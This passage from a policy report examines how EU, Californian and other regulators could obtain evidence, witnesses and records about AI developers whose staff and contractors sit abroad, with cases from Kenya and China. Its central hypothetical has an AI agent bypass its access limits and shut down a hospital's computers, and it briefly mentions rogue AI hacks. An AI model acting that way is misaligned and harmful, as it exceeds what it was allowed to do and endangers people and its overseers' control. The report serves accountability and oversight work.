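Kenya's government may not want such an investigation. Gathimba argues that it has effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs. In December 2024 President William Ruto assured the industry that nobody would be able to take it to court again. Kenya risks losing those jobs if a client leaves. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after a Meta contract ended, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

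### One contract, two authorities

Kenyan authorities can question the workers but have difficulty reaching the client. The client's home regulator can question the client but cannot compel answers from foreign workers abroad. The table assumes that each authority has a statutory reason to ask.

| Evidence | Who has it | A Kenyan authority | An American authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, shifts and counselling | Sama's Kenyan subsidiary | Can demand it | Can probably get it through Sama's American parent |
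| Labelling instructions | Sama and the client | Can demand Sama's copy | Can demand the client's copy |
| Finished labels, and what the client did with them | The client | Depends on the client | Can demand them |
| What workers saw and asked | The workers | Can summon them | Can only invite them |

This case is easier than most because Sama has its headquarters in the United States. Under the control test, the FTC could obtain pay records held in Nairobi without sending anything to Kenya. If the contractor were wholly Kenyan, the FTC would get only the copies that had reached the client.

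Neither the Kenyan nor the American authority can easily trace a warning from a labeller to the client. Suppose a labeller told a team leader in Nairobi that the instructions were producing bad labels, the team leader told a manager, and the manager mentioned it to the client on a call. The Kenyan authority could establish that the labeller had complained, and the American one could ask whether the client remembered the call. The two would have to cooperate to compare their findings, and Kenya has little incentive to help build a case against its own industry's customers.

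Witnesses may also leave the country before a regulator seeks their testimony. Many of the moderators came to Nairobi from other African countries, and Nothias writes that the hub's closure left many of them without work permits. A Kenyan summons is little more useful than an American one once a former moderator has gone home to Ethiopia or South Africa.

### What contracts can add

A developer can give a regulator access to its contractor's records only if the contractor has agreed to provide them. An audit clause lets the developer, or someone it appoints, inspect the contractor's files and premises. A record-keeping clause sets out which records the contractor must keep, such as every dated version of the labelling instructions and every question workers raised about them. A cooperation clause requires the contractor to help with a regulator's enquiries, for instance by releasing staff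 for interviews.

Such clauses avoid the problem of sending orders abroad, because the contractor has agreed to the duty itself. If the contractor refuses to comply, the client can withhold payment or sue. If the law requires the client to have these rights, a regulator at home can then penalise it for failing to use them.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank's contract with a technology supplier for a critical function must let both the bank and its supervisor inspect the supplier. The GDPR gives a company a right to audit firms that process personal data for it. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models do not require contracts to include inspection rights like these. They do require a provider to document where its training data came from, so the AI Office has grounds to ask about labelling, but the provider can answer only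 from what its contractor has given it.

The regulator still depends on the client to enforce the contract, and a client under investigation may be slow to do so. The client also has less leverage once the contract ends, because it has no more payments to withhold. OpenAI's work with Sama lasted only a few months, so a duty to keep records would have had to continue for years after the contract to help an investigator. The contractor must also impose the same duties on any firm or freelancer it subcontracts to. An audit gives access to files, but workers can still refuse to talk.

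Many labellers want to speak but have signed confidentiality agreements. These usually allow disclosures required by law, so a summons from a Kenyan court would free a labeller to answer, but an invitation from the FTC would not, because the labeller has no legal duty to accept it. The agreements therefore restrict workers most when they help a foreign regulator voluntarily, which is the only way most of them can help.

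American securities rules forbid using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations to the SEC. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who work for a company's contractors and subcontractors, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. A labeller in Nairobi who reported a European developer to the AI Office might qualify under the directive's wording. But if the labeller's employer, a Kenyan company, sued or dismissed them, a Kenyan court would have no duty to apply the directive.

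A developer could solve much of this by requiring its contractors to exempt communication with any regulator, at home or abroad, from their confidentiality agreements. This would do little harm to a developer with nothing to hide. In June 2022, however, lawyers for Facebook and Sama asked the Kenyan court to stop Motaung from talking to the press, according to Nothias. Fear of the employer can also silence workers. In another suit, brought by 30 former moderators, one who appears under the codename MAE accuses Meta and Sama of dismissing anyone who did not conform, according to Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

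### The founders of Manus

Labellers in Nairobi can talk to a foreign regulator if they accept the risk to their jobs, but the Chinese government can stop a witness from travelling, as it did with the founders of Manus. Manus, which makes an AI agent for tasks such as market research, started in Beijing and moved its office to Singapore in July 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In December Meta announced that it was buying Manus, for more than $2 billion, and that the start-up would close its operations in China.

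Chinese authorities soon said they would review the sale, noting that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, both based in Singapore, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). They could still travel within the country, according to Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* (2026). Both reports rely on the *Financial Times*, which cited people with knowledge of the matter.

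In late April China blocked the purchase. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it would be independent again. It is unclear whether the founders have since been allowed to leave China.

While Meta owned Manus, an American regulator could have ordered Meta to produce its subsidiary's records. After the split, the regulator would have to ask a company in Singapore. Manus also planned to delete some users' data on 24 August, according to *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anyone investigating what the agent had done for those users had less than two weeks to ask Manus to keep the data.

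*Fortune* notes that Beijing routinely bars people who may face investigation from leaving. Under China's exit and entry law, a government department can stop citizens from leaving if it decides that their departure may endanger national security or interests, and a similar provision covers foreigners. In July 2025 China confirmed that it had barred a Wells Fargo banker, an American citizen, from leaving because of a criminal case. Milder pressure can have the same effect. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading Chinese AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

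A witness who is banned from leaving China may be willing to testify and may have done nothing wrong, since an unpaid company debt or a review of a sale can be enough for a ban. Even an engineer who is free to travel may decide that a trip to Brussels to discuss an employer's safety tests is not worth the risk of being stopped from leaving next time.

### Questions by video

A witness who testifies by video call from China is still giving evidence in China, and Chinese authorities apply the Civil Procedure Law's limits on foreign evidence-gathering to testimony as well as documents. The US State Department warns American lawyers that taking a deposition there, meaning questioning a witness under oath before trial, could lead to their arrest, detention or deportation. A lawyer asking the questions from New York avoids that risk, but an interpreter or colleague sitting beside the witness still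 faces it.

The witness's own risk depends on the type of inquiry. In a criminal case, the witness would need official approval to testify. In a regulator's inquiry, the restrictions on handing over stored data clearly apply to an engineer who reads aloud from a training log, and less clearly to one who answers from memory. Either engineer could worry about discussing an advanced model, because the Counter-Espionage Law, which China widened in 2023 to cover documents and data relating to national security and interests, is vague.

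Since January 2024, Chinese courts have been able to question witnesses abroad by video through instant messaging tools, if both parties agree and the other country's law does not prohibit it. China does not give foreign courts the same freedom to question witnesses in China.

American litigants often avoid the problem by flying willing Chinese witnesses to Hong Kong, where lawyers may question them. People under an exit ban cannot make that trip, because Chinese law counts travel from the mainland to Hong Kong as leaving. Within the mainland, foreigners can lawfully obtain testimony only through the Chinese government. A foreign court can use the Hague Evidence Convention to have a Chinese judge put its questions to a witness. A regulator needs an arrangement like the one that let American audit investigators take testimony from Chinese accountants in 2022.

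Whether a call is lawful therefore depends on where the witness is at the time. In February 2026, an American regulator could have called Xiao in Singapore to ask how Manus handled its users' data. After the March meeting, it would have needed permission from the Chinese government, which was investigating him.

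## What regulators could obtain about a model developed in five countries

A developer with staff and contractors in several countries has witnesses under several legal systems. Suppose a Californian company sells a large language model in the EU. Its safety team works for a subsidiary in London. Its fine-tuning engineers, who adjust the model after the main training run, work for another subsidiary in Bengaluru. The company trained the model in Abu Dhabi on chips rented from an Emirati host, and a Kenyan contractor employs its labellers in Nairobi. It has an authorised representative in Dublin but no office in the EU.

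A firm in Lyon uses the model as an agent. The model bypasses its access limits and shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient suffers a serious injury. The EU AI Office and California's attorney general each want the safety file, the training logs, access to the model, the labelling instructions and an interview with the London-based engineer who approved the release.

The company earned $2 billion last year and used more than 10^26 operations to train the model. It therefore falls under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk and under SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful models. The table is based on the assumption that the company wants to keep selling in Europe.

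| Evidence | Who holds it | Whom the AI Office could order | Whom the attorney general could order | What law might forbid it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety file | London team and headquarters; part of it in Dublin | The company or its representative | The company | A British ministerial ban; legal privilege | Both get most of it |
| Training logs | The company, on the host's machines; the host has its own records | The company | The company | Emirati secrecy law | Both get the company's logs but not the host's |
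| Access to the model | Headquarters | The company | The company, probably only after suing | US export controls, if the AI Office wanted the weights | The AI Office can test the model; the attorney general starts as an ordinary customer |
| Labelling instructions | Headquarters and the Kenyan contractor | The company | The company | Little, unless they contain personal data | Both get the instructions; workers' questions may stay in Nairobi |
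| Interview | The engineer | Nobody | Nobody before a lawsuit | Little, if the engineer is willing | The AI Office gets a voluntary talk at best; the attorney general may get testimony much later |

### Documents, logs and the model

The company could hardly claim that it was unable to get the documents, because the Dublin representative must already have the technical documentation and, under the control test, headquarters must produce what its British and Indian subsidiaries hold. State attorneys general can also investigate under general powers that do not depend on any AI law. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in August over the break-in at Hugging Face, although OpenAI has its headquarters in California. California served its own subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*,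 2026).

British law could stop a foreign regulator from getting the papers held in London. Under the Protection of Trading Interests Act, a minister can forbid people in Britain to give a foreign authority documents held outside that authority's territory, for example because no court case has begun in its country. Ministers have seldom used this power, and they would have little reason to use it to protect an American company's safety file.

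Legal privilege is more likely to matter. After the incident, the company's American lawyers will probably write a report on what went wrong, and Californian law lets the company withhold it from the attorney general. In competition cases, EU courts protect only the advice of independent lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area. If they applied that rule to the AI Act, the Commission could demand the report.

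The company can copy its own training logs from Abu Dhabi as long as its contract with the host lasts. The host's records of chips and power use are much harder to get, because the AI Act does not let the AI Office question hosts, and a Californian subpoena has no force against an Emirati firm with no business in the state. A technician there who volunteered the records could face prosecution, since Emirati criminal law punishes people who reveal secrets they learned at work. The US federal government has more influence, because the Commerce Department attached security and reporting conditions when it approved chip exports to the Emirati firm G42 in November 2025.

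India's cybersecurity agency requires companies to keep system logs for 180 days, so a regulator that wanted logs from Bengaluru showing who had changed the model, and when, would need to ask for them within that time.

The AI Office is better placed than California's attorney general to examine the model itself, because it can demand a connection to the company's machines and fine the company for refusing. SB 53 gives California no such right. The attorney general could buy access like any customer, but would probably have to sue to test the version the company was running on the night of the incident.

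### The engineer in London

Neither the attorney general nor the AI Office could make the London engineer answer questions during an investigation. The AI Office cannot compel testimony. The attorney general can, but Californian law obliges only residents of the state to obey a subpoena to testify. In 2011 a California appeals court applied that rule to employees of a company that was a party to the case, holding that a judge could not order Toyota's employees in Japan to come to California for questioning.

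If the attorney general sued, the company would have to produce the person most qualified to speak on each topic, though that person might know about the release decision only from colleagues. The attorney general could also ask an English court, under the Hague Evidence Convention, to question the engineer. English judges treat almost any non-criminal case as civil for this purpose, including a Norwegian tax dispute that the House of Lords accepted in 1989. But the judges expect questions about particular facts, and the engineer may refuse to give self-incriminating answers.

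If an executive in San Francisco had approved the release, the attorney general could have questioned that executive within weeks. A company can therefore make its release decisions easier or harder to investigate by choosing who approves them.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely resembles SB 53 because the governor and legislature rewrote it to match, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Developers must also warn the authorities within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The table shows the main differences between the California Legislature's *California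 Senate Bill 53* (2025) and the text of RAISE that the New York State Senate published.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Territorial limit | None stated | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Deadline for other incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who may receive copies of those reports | State bodies and the federal government | "Other governmental entities" |
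| Contact for officials | Not required | Three named contacts |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower rules | For certain employees | None |

In the example, the company probably has to report the incident in California, because a loss of control that causes injury counts as a "critical safety incident". If the model had only broken into the hospital's network, the company might not have had to report it. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) criticizes the same gap in OpenAI's case.

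A company that breaks its own published framework also breaks SB 53, so the attorney general can ask specifically whether the engineer followed the framework for the release. If the company publishes a redacted document, it must keep the unredacted version for five years. This also helps the AI Office, which can demand the full text, because the company cannot easily say that it no longer exists.

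The weak point of California's SB 53 is checking whether developers comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to do this and must rely on the press, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, is more favorable to SB 53 but also calls for the state to strengthen independent assessment and get fuller information on serious incidents. The Assure Act, a California bill, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to model development, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026).

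As written, both laws cover foreign developers. SB 53 applies to any "person" who trains a model above 10^26 operations, which would include a laboratory in Hangzhou. But American courts limit a state's power to burden commerce outside its borders. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's territorial clause may help it survive a challenge on those grounds. California also has a good precedent, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the state's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, wherever farmers raised them.

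The laws would obtain little information from a foreign developer that ignored them. Their threshold for training compute is ten times the EU's, and by outside estimates DeepSeek's V3 used about 3% of it. RAISE does not cover firms that only host or build on someone else's model, so an American cloud company offering Chinese weights has no duty to report on them. New York forbids large developers to operate there without filing a disclosure statement, but the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The state would also have trouble collecting it from a company with no American assets, as Ofcom has had with 4chan.

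### Keeping the safety file within reach

The EU could require the Dublin representative to keep the whole safety file, not only the technical documentation. The file would include raw test results, staff objections and the record of who approved the release. The AI Office would then have the evidence in the EU even if the company left the market or its home government forbade it to answer.

A safety file describes the attacks that a model fails to resist, so sharing it with regulators creates a risk of theft. If ten countries held copies, hackers would have ten more places to steal one from. A government might also use the file to find weaknesses to exploit.

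A safer version would leave the file with the company and deposit only a cryptographic fingerprint of it in Dublin. The fingerprint is a short string of characters computed from the file by a standard formula, and changing a single word of the file changes the fingerprint. If the AI Office later ordered the company to produce the file, officials could recompute the fingerprint to check whether anybody had altered the file. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) mentions a similar idea, a signed ledger of a developer's code for later audit.

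The fingerprint would not help if the company refused to hand over the file or had left out an awkward message before making the deposit. But this company could hardly avoid handing over its file, so a regulator has more reason to worry about missing or altered records. A resident auditor would help with missing records. Scher points out that the American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at power plants since 1978. An auditor in San Francisco could read the London team's test results on the company's network without anyone sending an order to Britain. A resident auditor would cost far more than a fingerprint, so the arrangement makes sense only for the few largest developers.

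### Interviews as a condition of sale

The EU could also refuse to let a company sell a model with systemic risk unless it named the people who approved the release and made them available for questioning. The company would write the duty to be available into their contracts, and it would continue for a period after they left. Officials would then not need a summons to question someone in London.

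Some companies would leave a country rather than comply, as Chub AI left Australia. Such departures matter most to small countries. A large developer would probably accept a few interviews to keep its European customers, much as most Chinese companies kept their New York listings after Beijing let inspectors question their auditors.

The worry that repressive governments would copy the rule is harder to answer. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition voting app from their stores, reportedly after officials threatened to prosecute local staff. A government that could require an engineer to attend an interview in its capital could then stop them from leaving, as China did with the founders of Manus.

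The EU could reduce this risk by holding interviews in the engineer's own country or by video, with a lawyer present, and by penalising only the company, and only for obstruction. Governments with harsher rules would then find it more difficult to defend them as copies of the European one. These limits would not restrain a government that ignores such comparisons, but Moscow did not need a European precedent to pressure Apple's and Google's staff.

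### Interviews under an AI treaty

Researchers who design treaties to limit AI development have considered the same problem, since each signatory would want to know whether the others were complying. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for detecting hidden computing facilities. Four include interviews or other human intelligence, and five include protection for whistleblowers.

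*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that many people would have to keep a violation secret. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. Employees who agreed to lie might contradict each other under questioning. To protect trade secrets, inspectors would ask only questions within a scope agreed beforehand.

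The argument is weaker for a single release decision. Perhaps five people knew why the London engineer approved the model, and a group that small could agree on a false account. Baker and colleagues concede that a violator could rely on a small, carefully vetted group, and that automation may reduce the number of people involved in building a model. By late 2026, AI was already writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

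The proposals differ over who should protect the witness. Scher suggests that the researcher's home country might oversee the interview, and cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to question staff. Oversight by the home country could prevent misconduct by inspectors, but it would also silence a researcher who feared that country's government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes interviews on neutral ground with guarantees of safety.

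The United Nations tried something similar in Iraq in 2002, when the Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to question scientists without Iraqi observers and to take them and their families abroad. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, told the Council in March 2003 that inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews and that ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. The inspectors left later that month without having interviewed anyone abroad. Scientists with relatives, colleagues and careers in a country may not trust a foreign promise to protect them. Scher also warns that governments could misuse verification measures for political repression.

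### Records from subcontractors

Audit clauses could cover much of what is missing in Nairobi and Abu Dhabi if the law required the company to include them in its contracts. Cost is the main problem in Nairobi, where a $50,000 on-site audit would equal about a quarter of the value of OpenAI's contracts with Sama. Keeping records costs almost nothing, so a sensible rule would require it of every contractor and reserve on-site audits for large contracts.

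In Abu Dhabi the difficulty is bargaining power, because developers are short of chips and a host with plenty of them can refuse to sign. The EU could ask for less, such as the billing records that a host prepares anyway, and make the developer responsible for getting them. A developer that could not get them would have to switch to another host or explain to the AI Office why it had not switched.

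### Whistleblowers outside the EU

Staff abroad can also contact a regulator directly. The AI Office opened its reporting channel in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, and officials can ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. An engineer in Bengaluru could use it, and might explain what the safety file leaves out.

The law protects such people unevenly. SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed this group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to foreign regulators. The London engineer's job probably qualifies, but the law may not cover employees of a British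 subsidiary. It does not protect the Nairobi labellers.

British law would give the engineer more help. It protects workers who report breaches of foreign law and voids contract terms that would silence them. But the AI Office is not on Britain's official list of regulators for such reports, so the engineer would have to meet stricter conditions, such as having already told the employer or having good reason to fear reprisals. India's 2014 whistleblower statute concerns public officials, so the Bengaluru staff would have little protection.

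Retaliation against whistleblowers is common. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation and 13% received death threats. These 30 cases may not be typical, since people whose reports caused no trouble are seldom studied. Anonymity protects whistleblowers less in a small team, where managers can work out who knew a particular fact.

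OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Duball writes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that they had allegedly shared it with independent evaluators. The researchers dispute the company's account, according to the Associated Press. The case shows how narrowly SB 53 protects staff disclosures, because the law does not list outside evaluators among the people whom staff may safely tell.

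Whistleblowers abroad can get American rewards more easily than American protection from retaliation. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and Scher puts the total since 2010 at more than $2 billion. The EU pays no such rewards. In September 2014 the SEC awarded more than $30 million to someone living abroad. A month earlier, a federal appeals court had held that the law authorizing these awards did not protect a Taiwanese compliance officer whom Siemens dismissed in China.

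The EU could deal with part of this by holding the parent company responsible for its whole group. If a subsidiary in Bengaluru dismissed an engineer for writing to the AI Office, the Commission could fine the parent, which wants to keep selling in Europe. The engineer would still be out of work, so the remedy would also have to include compensation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would go further by offering asylum and safe-conduct papers to whistleblowers, including contractors' staff.

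Companies fear that employees will use a protected whistleblowing channel to leak trade secrets or pursue grudges. But AI Office officials are bound by professional secrecy, and an anonymous tip proves nothing until they check it. Officials could at least learn from tips which document to ask for. Among the measures Scher reviews, whistleblowing is one of the least open to abuse by governments.

### Agreements between regulators

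In this example, California and the EU could achieve more together. The attorney general can summon executives in San Francisco, and the AI Office can test the model. If an executive testified that the safety team had checked the model's ability to break into computers, evaluators could examine the model's behavior and judge whether the testimony was plausible.

The US Constitution bars states from making agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent, but state agencies do sign non-binding declarations with foreign regulators. California's privacy agency signed one with its French counterpart in 2024 and another with the Korean privacy commission in 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American state laws and foreign rules are converging on four measures, including published safety frameworks, so officials on both sides would be exchanging similar documents.

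The statutes matter more than the declarations. California's SB 53 does not mention sharing incident reports with foreign regulators, while New York's law allows sharing with "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include the AI Office. The three contacts that each large developer must name in New York must also handle enquiries from such entities. A one-line amendment could let California share reports in the same way.

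A company might reasonably object that it cannot control where its secrets go once one regulator shares them with another. Intelligence services deal with this through the "third party rule", which bars the recipient from passing information on without the supplier's consent. The draft treaty cites this rule as a precedent, and a declaration between California and the EU could adopt it. Regulators could also refuse to make information-sharing arrangements with governments that would use the information against critics.

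The US government could be a greater obstacle, since it has attacked European online rules and might press a state not to help enforce them. Britain might be easier. If Parliament enacts the government's proposed power to inspect AI companies, a British regulator could question the London safety team, but it could share the answers with the AI Office only if the new law allowed it.
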